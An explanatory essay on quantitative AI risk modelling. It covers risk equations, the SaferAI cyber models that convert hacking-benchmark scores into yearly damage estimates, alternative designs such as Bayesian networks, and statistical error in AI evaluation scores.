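# Quantitative AI risk modelling and the quality of its input data

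## What a quantitative AI risk model estimates

A quantitative AI risk model is an explicit calculation that links a cause, such as a new ability of an AI system, to the likelihood and size of a harm. It produces a figure such as dollars of damage a year, deaths a year, or the probability that a year's losses will exceed some amount. Nuclear engineers have made such calculations since the 1970s, but they are new for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a European Union code of practice already calls on the developers who sign it to estimate and model systemic risks. Much of the detailed work so far concerns cyber attacks, where AI already adds to the risk and analysts can count losses in dollars.

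Safety engineers define risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition, taken from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, to AI. It also cites an older formulation by Kaplan and Garrick, which adds the scenario, a defined path from a cause to a harm. Without a scenario, there is little to estimate. Nobody can put a sensible number on "AI-enabled cybercrime" in general, but an analyst can at least attempt one for a particular type of criminal targeting a particular type of company by a particular method.

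Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, sort cyber scenarios by attacker, target and type of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, from which they select a small set based on past attacks, plausibility and how AI is likely to help. A total from this set covers only the chosen scenarios, and they acknowledge that their selection favours kinds of attack that have happened before.

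### The risk equation

Within a scenario, the calculation is a product of three terms:

Risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI could change either. Easier tools may attract people who would never have tried, and automation may let an existing group attack more often. They also break down the probability of success by the steps an attacker must complete in sequence. Each of these quantities is a risk factor.

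Suppose 100 criminal groups attack mid-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An attack succeeds only if the group breaks into the company's network, spreads to the machines that hold important data, and locks the files before anyone intervenes.

| Risk factor | Invented value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 100 attackers |
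| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 1,000 attempts a year |
| Chance of step 1, breaking in | 0.5 | 500 attempts remain |
| Chance of step 2, spreading | 0.4 | 200 attempts remain |
| Chance of step 3, locking the files | 0.2 | 40 successes a year |
| Damage per success | $250,000 | $10 million a year |

These values are round numbers chosen for illustration and do not come from data. The three chances multiply to 0.04, so one attempt in 25 succeeds.

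Each chance applies only to attempts that have passed the step before. The 0.4 is the chance that a group already inside the network spreads further. The chance that a new attempt gets that far is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so an expert who misread the question and gave 0.2 instead of 0.4 would halve the final result. The $10 million is an average over many years. A scenario with one successful attack per century, costing $1 billion, has the same average but would require very different precautions.

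Risk management standards accept estimates in words or in semi-quantitative form as well as numbers, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Murray and colleagues prefer numbers largely because other people can check them. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute, but a forecast of a tenfold rise looks wrong if yearly losses stay flat. Touzet and colleagues also prefer numbers but warn that readers tend to give a precise-looking figure more weight than it deserves. The product above would look just as precise if every value in the table were wrong by a factor of three.

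### Capability as a source of risk

Most AI developers' safety rules set thresholds for what an AI system can do, rather than for risk in this sense. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the company's threshold for cyber attacks. An AI system reaches the "Critical" level if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold.

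The definition doesn't specify a number of attackers, a frequency or a sum of money. In the ransomware example, the ability to find unknown flaws most directly affects the first step, breaking in. To estimate how the $10 million would change, an analyst would also have to know how many criminal groups can use the system, whether its safeguards stop them, how often they would attack, and how well the victims' other defences hold. A system offered to a dozen vetted security firms would pose a different risk from the same system offered to the whole public, even though its capability would be identical. Jackson and colleagues therefore call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", and Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model.

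A capability threshold still has a practical advantage, because a developer can test for it before release without guessing how criminals behave. Reaching the threshold triggers further work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the thresholds, a system at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. The company also commits to evaluating how likely severe harms are once a system is in use. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as models approached or reached its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

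In aviation, by contrast, the threshold applies to an outcome. A US Federal Aviation Administration rule that Murray and colleagues cite requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can use any design that meets this limit.

### Baseline and uplift

Criminals attacked companies before they had AI, so total damage does not measure what AI adds. Analysts therefore estimate the risk in each scenario twice, once assuming attackers do not use AI (the baseline) and once assuming they do. Uplift is the change that AI use causes in one risk factor or in the whole risk. If the $10 million is the baseline, and AI help raises the chance of the third step from 0.2 to 0.4, the yearly figure becomes $20 million and the uplift is $10 million.

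Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so in the example the probability of the first step can at most double and that of the third can at most grow fivefold. Even if AI made all three steps certain, the damage would reach $250 million a year, 25 times the baseline. The number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success have no such ceiling, so a bad estimate of one of these can push the result much further upwards than a bad estimate of a step's probability.

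Murray and colleagues draw their baselines from historical rates and case studies, which an expert in the field then reviews. This works for cybercrime, which has a long record. But an AI system cannot escape its operators' control in a world without AI, so that scenario has no baseline in the ordinary sense. Even for cyber attacks, it is getting harder to compare attacks made with and without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on unaided attacks to become scarce as attackers build AI into their routine work in ways that outsiders cannot see. They expect that researchers may then have to measure uplift directly, with recruited participants.

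### Three kinds of input

The values in a real table would come from sources of very different character, which Jackson and colleagues group as experimental, historical and expert.

Experimental inputs come from assessments, which are structured tests of AI systems. The cheapest is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as Cybench's hacking puzzles of graded difficulty. An uplift study costs more but comes closer to the quantity of interest, because it compares how well people perform a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues describe how Righetti (2025) reasoned from a hypothetical uplift result, in which AI help raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. Righetti estimated how much more probable this would make an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. Such a study would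 only measure what students can do in a laboratory, so the epidemic estimate also needs assumptions about who would want to start an epidemic and what would stop them.

Historical inputs are records of past events, such as the more than 12,000 real-world cases of AI use in cyber attacks from which Rodriguez and colleagues chose representative attacks to analyse. Such records can help estimate quantities that laboratory tests do not measure, such as how many attack groups are active and how much a successful attack costs. Historical records are less useful for estimating how much AI contributed to the outcome, because the usual registers of software vulnerabilities do not note whether the attacker had AI help.

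Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps, through a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates called expert elicitation. Murray and colleagues, for example, ask specialists how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to an AI system could develop a particular type of malware, if a certain coding task is the hardest the system can solve. Each specialist gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. These answers convert a test score into a risk factor, which no existing dataset does. However, they are not fully independent of the model's other inputs. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or incidents to start from, so a flaw in a benchmark can enter the calculation a second time through experts who relied on it.

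### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even if every value in the ransomware table were exactly right, the damage would differ from year to year, because 1,000 attempts with a 4% chance of success each do not produce exactly 40 successes every time. If the attempts are independent, the number of successes falls between about 28 and 52 in 19 years out of 20, and the damage between about $7 million and $13 million. This is aleatory uncertainty, variation in outcomes that would remain even if every risk factor were known. The range of damage would be much wider if a few attacks cost a hundred times as much as the rest.

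Now suppose that nobody knows whether the chance of the third step is 0.1 or 0.4. The yearly average could then be $5 million or $20 million, even after averaging out random variation between years. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which better data could reduce. Touzet and colleagues regard it as the dominant kind of uncertainty for advanced AI. They attribute it to the thin historical record, outside researchers' limited access to AI systems, and the difficulty of interpreting how those systems work.

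The distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty affects what a published range means. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for epistemic ranges only. They draw one value for each risk factor, calculate the resulting average damage, and repeat this many times. A 90% range from this procedure describes where the long-run average probably lies, and damage in the coming year could fall well outside it. They concede that their method probably understates the total risk where rare, very large losses make up much of it. Their method can support the claim "We are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion", but "There is a 90% chance of more than $1 billion in damage next year" would also require modelling aleatory uncertainty.

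### Origin in nuclear safety

Multiplying along a chain of events developed as a response to a problem the US Atomic Energy Commission faced in the 1950s and 1960s. The Commission could estimate how bad a reactor accident would be, but it could not credibly estimate how likely one was. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that a 1957 report put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, and based its probability on a poll of experts. Later estimates differed widely. One allowed for a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation. Another put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year, which the Commission's regulatory staff judged useless.

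Bell Labs devised the fault tree in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. An event tree works forward from an initial failure through the success or failure of each safety system. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed a team that applied both techniques to whole nuclear power plants in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400. The risks had to be "estimated, rather than measured", because no US commercial plant had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. But pumps, valves and human operators had failed often enough to leave records, which the team could use to compute the chance of such an accident.

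The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a chance of one in 200 each year for a fleet of 100 reactors. It then considered 140,000 combinations of possible releases, weather and population, and put the chance of an accident with ten or more deaths at about one in 3 million per plant per year. The team judged that its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. Fierce criticism led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reject part of the study in 1979, but the agency now describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment.

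AI lacks much of what made that decomposition possible. The reactor team knew from physics that a large release requires molten fuel, so it could narrow thousands of conceivable accidents to those that end in a melt. Even so, it admitted that it could not prove its list complete. No comparable condition narrows the list for a general-purpose AI system, and people put such systems to uses their developers never listed. An analyst also cannot take the system apart like a cooling circuit. Training produces the system's behaviour by adjusting billions of numerical values, and Touzet and colleagues stress that developers have no blueprint showing how it might fail.

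There are few past cases, and they provide little information about the worst outcomes. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues can use the lack of attacks in recent years only to set an upper bound on their frequency. Attackers also adapt, unlike mechanical parts such as valves. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign in which the attacker learns from 100 failures before making the 101st attempt. A success rate based on the early attempts would therefore understate the danger of the later ones.

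Data on AI also age quickly. The findings of an uplift study apply to one AI system, which a stronger one may replace within months, whereas engineers can use a pump's failure rate for as long as the pump stays in service. Murray and colleagues look only one year ahead.

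## How a test score is turned into an estimate of damage

A hacking benchmark gives the percentage of tasks solved, but a decision-maker wants to know how much damage to expect. Murray and colleagues estimate that damage in six steps. An analyst first chooses scenarios, splits each into risk factors, and estimates the baseline. Test results enter only at the fourth step, when the analyst chooses key risk indicators, which are usually benchmark scores. The analyst then maps those scores to values of the risk factors and combines the factors into a distribution of yearly damage.

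*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyber attack. Its nine risk models are known as the SaferAI cyber models, after the AI risk organisation that led the work.

### Scenarios, risk factors and the baseline

The nine scenarios differ in attacker, target and method. Attackers range from OC1 to OC5 on the research institute RAND's scale of operational capacity. OC1 covers amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend on an operation, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

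The team split scenarios into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. A tactic becomes a step only if failing at it would stop the whole attack. In some scenarios the team gave preparatory tactics, such as gathering information about the victim, a 100% chance of success. Better preparation then has to be represented as a higher chance of success at a later step.

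It is not obvious how finely to divide an attack into steps. Narrow steps are easier to match to a benchmark, and they show where a defence would help most. But Murray and colleagues point out that an expert estimating a broad step, such as whether a group will get in, can draw on how often groups do get in, by any route. If the analyst lists the routes instead, the estimate omits any route missing from the list. Experts may also picture different routes for different steps, in which case multiplying their answers gives an estimate for an attack that nobody would carry out.

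The baseline for ransomware against small and medium-sized companies shows what the third step produces. The attackers are gangs of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. Murray and colleagues assume 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. Nine steps can fail. The best estimates for single steps run from 50% for running malicious code on the victim's machines to about 90% for collecting the victim's files, yet the chance of passing all nine is only 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery rather than ransom. The baseline is therefore

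10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, the team calculated that ransoms would bring each gang about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before costs, and judged this plausible. Such a check would expose a hundredfold error but would be unlikely to expose a twofold one.

### From a score to a risk factor

The team examined two dozen cyber benchmarks for use as key risk indicators. It looked for tests that the best AI systems had not yet mastered, that other researchers trusted, that resembled real attacks, and whose tasks it could rank by difficulty. All except Cybench and BountyBench failed, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system for grading. Cybench rates the difficulty of its hacking puzzles by the time the fastest human team needed to solve them. BountyBench tests whether an AI system can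 find, exploit or repair real software flaws that companies have paid outsiders to report. It doesn't rank its tasks by difficulty, so the team had a language model rank them and asked a security expert to check part of the ranking.

Each risk factor depends on only one benchmark. The small-company ransomware scenario uses BountyBench scores to estimate the chances of breaking in and running code, the number of gangs, and the number of attempts. It uses Cybench scores to estimate the chances of spreading through the network and encrypting the data, as well as the damage. Some of these pairings are weak. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, and Murray and colleagues concede that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either score.

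Experts then estimate each factor on the assumption that a particular task is the hardest an AI system can solve. "Can solve" means that the system succeeds more than nine times out of ten on this task and on easier ones, and mostly fails on harder ones. The experts do this for about five tasks of rising difficulty, and Murray and colleagues encourage them to consider what else such a system could probably do. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert makes 50 estimates per scenario, every one with a range. To save effort, the team skips steps whose baseline chance of success is at least 85%, because AI can hardly improve it.

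The analyst can interpolate between the answers. Suppose an expert puts the chance of locking a victim's files at 0.25 if the hardest task the AI system can do is the tenth-easiest, and at 0.35 if it is the twentieth. Linear interpolation gives 0.30 for a system whose limit is the fifteenth task. The SaferAI cyber models instead round down to the nearest task for which they have estimates, which would give 0.25 here. Everything else being equal, the estimated damage would be a sixth lower than with interpolation.

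Real AI systems do not solve every task up to a certain difficulty and fail every harder one. The best published BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues could find came from OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, running the o3 model. It found the flaw in five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To get a single limit, the team added these five ranks, which gives 113. It then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would bring the total to 120. The team therefore treated the system as one that solves the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones.

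For Cybench, the researchers started from the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 tasks, and assumed that these were the 20 easiest. They then rounded down to the nearest task for which they had estimates. Language models had given estimates for the 19th task, which took the fastest human team 43 minutes. Human experts had worked with fewer tasks, so the nearest was the 11th, which took 11 minutes. The same AI system therefore counts as less capable in the version based on human estimates.

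### Combining the factors

The sixth step starts with the logic of the attack. If the attacker must pass every step, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, which Murray and colleagues call an AND gate:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Some steps can be passed in more than one way. Suppose a criminal can break in with a phishing email, which works 30% of the time, or through an unrepaired software flaw, which works 40% of the time. If the criminal can try both, and the two outcomes are independent, an OR gate gives the chance that at least one works:

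P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

The result is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.58. If trying one route rules out the other, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the victim, the analyst uses a CHOICE gate instead. If half the criminals take each route, the chance of success is then 0.35. The difference between 0.58 and 0.35 comes entirely from an assumption about how criminals behave, which neither benchmark tests. Murray and colleagues also assume that no unlisted route leads to success, which lowers the estimate. A fuller calculation would add a small "leak" probability for such routes.

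Next, the analyst turns each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the Beta distribution, a curve confined to values between 0 and 1. Its height at a value x is proportional to

x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1)

and the analyst picks α and β so that the curve fits the expert's answers. Take an expert whose best guess is 0.30 and who is 90% confident that the true value lies between 0.14 and 0.56. Setting α to 4 and β to 8 fits these answers closely. The mean of the curve is α / (α + β), or 0.33, which is above the best guess because the range stretches further upwards than downwards.

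Numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars can exceed 1, so they need a different curve. The PERT distribution is a Beta curve stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, with its peak at the most likely value m. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

With a minimum of 60 attackers, a most likely value of 120 and a maximum of 360, the mean is 150. A fitting procedure adjusts the minimum and maximum until the curve matches the expert's stated range and confidence, so they may differ from the lowest and highest plausible values the expert gave. The simulation can never draw a value above the fitted maximum, which matters for quantities such as damage, where a few extreme cases may account for much of the total.

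In both examples the mean is higher than the best guess. Murray and colleagues cite research showing that experts tend to report the most likely value, but expected damage depends on the mean. Multiplying best guesses, as in the $102 million baseline, therefore gives only a rough estimate of expected damage.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values for the risk factors. In each round, the computer picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's curves. One published set of results comes from 100,000 rounds.

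The simulation draws all the factors from one expert at a time, which preserves the tendency of some experts to give high answers throughout. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers to make 10 attempts each per year, and another expects 200 to make 20 each. Their answers imply 1,000 and 4,000 attempts a year, an average of 2,500. If the simulation mixed their answers, half of the draws would give 2,000 attempts, the average would fall to 2,250, and the experts would seem to disagree less than they do. For any one expert and AI system, however, the simulation still treats errors in different factors as largely independent.

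### The ransomware example with AI

The invented ransomware example had a baseline of $10 million a year. Suppose that the factors are independent and that the mapping gives the following mean values for criminals who use a particular AI system.

| Risk factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio | Running result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 120 attackers |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 1,440 attempts a year |
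| Chance of step 1, breaking in | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 864 attempts remain |
| Chance of step 2, spreading | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 432 attempts remain |
| Chance of step 3, locking the files | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | about 130 successes a year |
| Damage per success | $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | about $38.9 million a year |

The damage is 3.9 times the baseline, although none of the six factors has grown by more than 50%. An analyst who judged each change separately might call them all modest.

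Dividing the $28.9 million increase among the factors is harder. Raising only the third step from 0.2 to 0.3 would add $5 million, and the increases from changing each factor alone add up to only $15.5 million. The other $13.4 million arises because the changes multiply one another. The SaferAI cyber models therefore compare logarithms, since the logarithms of the factors' ratios add up exactly to the logarithm of the overall ratio. By this measure, the higher chance of success accounts for 60% of the increase in the example, the larger number of attacks for 27%, and the greater damage per success for 13%.

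### Results of the SaferAI cyber models

Murray and colleagues calculated the risk in each scenario at three levels of AI capability: the baseline, the best AI systems for which they had scores in October 2025, and a hypothetical system that solves every task in both benchmarks. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For all nine scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five experts.

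| Attacker | Attack | Estimated risk with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, lone amateur | Phishing to divert invoice payments | Higher, with the largest proportional rise |
| OC2, one to three people | Data theft with purchased passwords, then extortion | Higher |
| OC2, one to three people | Phishing to steal and resell login details | Higher |
| OC3, gang of about ten | Flooding a company's servers with traffic, in some cases for ransom | Higher |
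| OC3, gang of about ten | Ransomware against small and medium-sized companies | Higher |
| OC3, gang of about ten | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| OC4, leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a regional power company | Higher |
| OC4, leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a large power company | Higher |
| OC5, top unit of a leading state | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | Lower |

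The estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and was higher still for the hypothetical system. The team had selected scenarios where it expected AI to help, so this result is weak evidence of how often AI helps attackers in general.

The two decreases are more doubtful. The language model's written rationale was that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is conceivable, although a capable group could stop using a tool that did not help. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The baselines often had wide, lopsided ranges, while the language model's estimates tended to have narrower, more symmetrical ones. In the PERT example, a range of 60 to 360 attackers with a most likely value of 120 gave a mean of 150. If the range narrows to between 90 and 150 and the most likely value stays at 120, the mean drops to 120 and the estimated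 risk falls by a fifth. Similar drops in several factors would compound.

None of the four kinds of risk factor (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) drove the increase across all scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the language model predicted that more frequent attacks would attract the police. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The ransomware and sabotage scenarios had versions with small and large targets, to test whether AI would let attackers take on bigger ones. For ransomware, there was no clear sign of this, because the number of gangs rose for small companies but hardly at all for large ones. For sabotage of power companies, the evidence was mixed, since the number of attackers grew more for the large target but the number of successful attacks grew less.

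Even single factors have wide ranges. In the small-company ransomware scenario, the language model's estimate of the most likely number of gangs rose from the baseline of 10 to about 12 with 2025 AI, with a 90% range of 4 to 58. Since damage is proportional to the number of gangs, this factor alone could change the damage estimate about fifteenfold.

For the same scenario, the human experts' estimates rose more steeply between the easiest and hardest BountyBench tasks than between the easiest and hardest Cybench tasks, so a new BountyBench result would tend to move the estimate more. Murray and colleagues cannot say why. Finding flaws in real software may be more relevant to the factors being estimated, or the five BountyBench tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty. The two benchmarks were also used to estimate different factors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the benchmark.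 The BountyBench data was also older. Its public leaderboard had no results for the newest AI systems, so the team thinks its own estimates for 2025 are probably too low.

Other assumptions push the estimates upwards. The SaferAI cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI system without safeguards, and they leave out any new defences that companies might adopt in response. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They consider the results useful for comparisons, such as ranking the attack steps that defenders should look at first.

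### Designs that need other data

The SaferAI cyber models need a benchmark with ranked tasks, as well as experts who can answer dozens of questions about it. Other designs have different requirements.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that most companies' thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs, which don't show how close an AI system is to an unacceptable risk. They propose a Bayesian network that analysts would update as evidence arrives. The network is a diagram of variables, each with several possible states, and arrows that show which variables influence which. Variables without incoming arrows have a starting probability for each state. Every other variable has a separate set of probabilities for each combination of states of the variables that influence it.

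A network with two variables shows how updating works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system can write phishing emails of expert quality. An attack succeeds 10% of the time with such emails and 2% of the time without them. The overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 3.6%. If a test then shows that the emails are of expert quality, the chance of success rises to 10%. Updating also works from effect to cause. If an attack using the system succeeds before anyone has run the test, the chance that the system writes expert-quality emails rises from 20% to 0.02 / 0.036, or 56%. The SaferAI cyber models are also Bayesian networks in form, but they have too few links between steps to support this kind of backward reasoning.

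The design is useful because it can combine expert opinion with field data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, and using a larger number for a more confident expert. An estimate of 30% with a weight of 20 observations counts as 6 successes in 20 attempts. If investigators later record 25 successes in 50 real attempts, the combined estimate is 31 out of 70, or 44%. With a weight of 200, the same evidence would raise the estimate only to 34%. If an overconfident expert is wrong, the network's estimate can therefore stay close to the wrong value for a long time.

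The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of links. A variable that depends on three others, each with three possible states, needs 27 sets of probabilities. Murray and colleagues met the same problem on a smaller scale. Linking a factor to two benchmarks with five levels each would have required 25 estimates instead of five, which is one reason they use a single benchmark per factor. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to start with small or medium-sized networks for narrow questions, and they use phishing as an example. Somebody still has to decide what probability from the network is too high, and they do not propose a specific threshold.

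Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask for much less precision. Their framework is meant for harms with little or no historical record, where they think that a precise probability would have no basis. Assessors place the likelihood and the severity of each harm in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. For likelihood, they suggest three questions in place of a full attack sequence:

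P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

An assessor can answer these questions with test results, observations of similar AI systems or reasoned argument, and does not need a ranked benchmark or a count of attackers. The approach therefore also works for loss of control, where such counts do not exist.

Broad bands can also hide large changes in risk. In the ransomware example, the $10 million baseline and the $38.9 million with AI would both fall in a band from $10 million to $100 million, so a nearly fourfold rise would leave the rating unchanged. The bands also don't stop uncertainty from growing when probabilities are multiplied. If each of the three probabilities is known only to within a factor of 10, their product can range over a factor of 1,000. An estimate that broad may be the best available for deciding whether a catastrophe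 is a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-million event, but an insurer setting next year's ransomware premiums would need a more precise one.

Analysts can also measure what an attack costs the attacker. Jackson and colleagues note that the AI developer Magic already defines part of its cyber threshold this way, as a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find new flaws or break into critical infrastructure. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) ask experts for the relative cost of each phase of an attack. A phase that takes at least 10% of the total resources counts as a bottleneck, and the analyst then examines how much AI could reduce its cost. If finding a flaw takes 60% of an attack's budget and AI halves that cost, the whole attack becomes 30% cheaper. If AI halves the cost of a phase that takes 2%, the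 attack becomes only 1% cheaper, even if the AI system scores very well on that task.

This design does not require anyone to estimate a probability of success, and Murray and colleagues grant that it may give a simpler notion of uplift. They prefer probabilities because costs mix money, time and knowledge, which are hard to express in one unit. To turn a 30% fall in the cost of an attack into a yearly loss, an analyst would also have to estimate how many more attacks criminals would launch as a result.

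## Errors in the test scores themselves

Most of these designs start from test scores and treat them as correct. An AI system that solves 22 of Cybench's 40 tasks scores 55%, but it would probably not solve exactly 55% of another 40 tasks of the same kind. Chance accounts for some of the difference, and an analyst can calculate how much. Other errors consistently make a score too high or too low, and a longer test of the same kind would not remove them.

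### Random error

The usual measure of random error in a score is its standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a test score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks the system solved and n is the number of tasks. For a system that solved 22 of 40 tasks, the score is 55% and the standard error is 7.9 percentage points. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which is about 15 points, so it runs from 40% to 70%. Halving the width of this range would take four times as many tasks.

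In the earlier interpolation example, an AI system that could complete tasks up to the fifteenth had a 0.30 chance of locking a victim's files, and each further task it could complete raised that chance by 0.01. On a 40-task test, a score of 15 is uncertain by about six tasks either way. If the same straight line holds over that range, the chance could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.36, so random error in one score could move the damage estimate by a fifth in either direction.

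The formula is elementary, but AI developers long published most scores without error bars. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged developers to report them. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unlimited, imaginary supply of similar questions. The error bar then shows how far the score may lie from the average over that supply. When designers pick tasks by hand to cover a range of difficulty, the draw is not random, so the error bar is only a rough guide.

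AI systems also give different answers when asked the same question again. Running the test several times and averaging the results reduces this part of the error, but not the part that comes from which questions happen to be on the test. In one of Miller's examples, where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, a second answer to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Even endless repetition would cut it by only two thirds, leaving the standard error at 58% of its original size.

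Comparisons between two systems are less certain than either score alone. If one system scores 55% and another 65% on separate sets of 40 tasks, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 21 points. Miller recommends giving both systems the same tasks and analysing the difference on each one, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different systems. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the margin shrinks to about 15 points, which is still too wide to tell which system is better.

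### Small tests and related tasks

The usual formula for the standard error becomes unreliable when a test is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests of AI systems whose true ability they had set themselves. With 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula fails most visibly when scores are close to 0% or 100%. For example, a system that solves every task gets a standard error of zero, which implies that it is certain to solve every similar task.

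Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian ranges or a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's range includes every true rate under which the observed result would not be surprising.

| Result | 95% range, usual formula | 95% range, Wilson's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 22 of 40 | 40% to 70% | 40% to 69% |
| 5 of 47 | 2% to 19% | 5% to 23% |
| 38 of 40 | 88% to 102% | 83% to 99% |
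| 40 of 40 | 100% to 100% | 91% to 100% |

The second row is the BountyBench result that the SaferAI cyber models used for o3. The true rate for tasks of that kind could be twice the observed 11%, or less than half.

Both formulas assume that each task supplies separate information. This is wrong if several questions concern the same passage of text, or if several hacking puzzles turn on the same flaw, because a system that fails one of them will probably fail the others. In a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If each source supplies m tasks, and ρ is the correlation between tasks from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of

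1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on real test results. One experiment used school mathematics problems generated by filling templates with different names and numbers. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. At that correlation, 100 problems, ten from each of ten templates, carry about as much information as 13 unrelated ones (100 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7). Scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points with ten templates, compared with 2.7 points when each of the 100 problems came from a different template. Ranges that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

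The effect was much smaller for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems repair real software. The typical correlation between tasks from the same software project was below 0.04. Choosing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points, making the score about as precise as one from 26 random tasks.

Most statistical corrections estimate the correlation from the test itself, but a test with two or three sources contains too little information for that. Qiu instead used the public results of earlier AI systems. Results from ten systems were enough to predict, usually within a few percent, how much the error would grow for a typical new system on tasks from two or more projects. An analyst could do the same for a cyber benchmark if its operators published results for each task.

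### Rare behaviour

For some risk factors, the relevant result is how often a system does something dangerous, such as giving a user instructions for a weapon. Developers hope to see no such failures, but when a test finds none, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. A better approach is to find the highest true failure rate r at which seeing no failures would not be surprising. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

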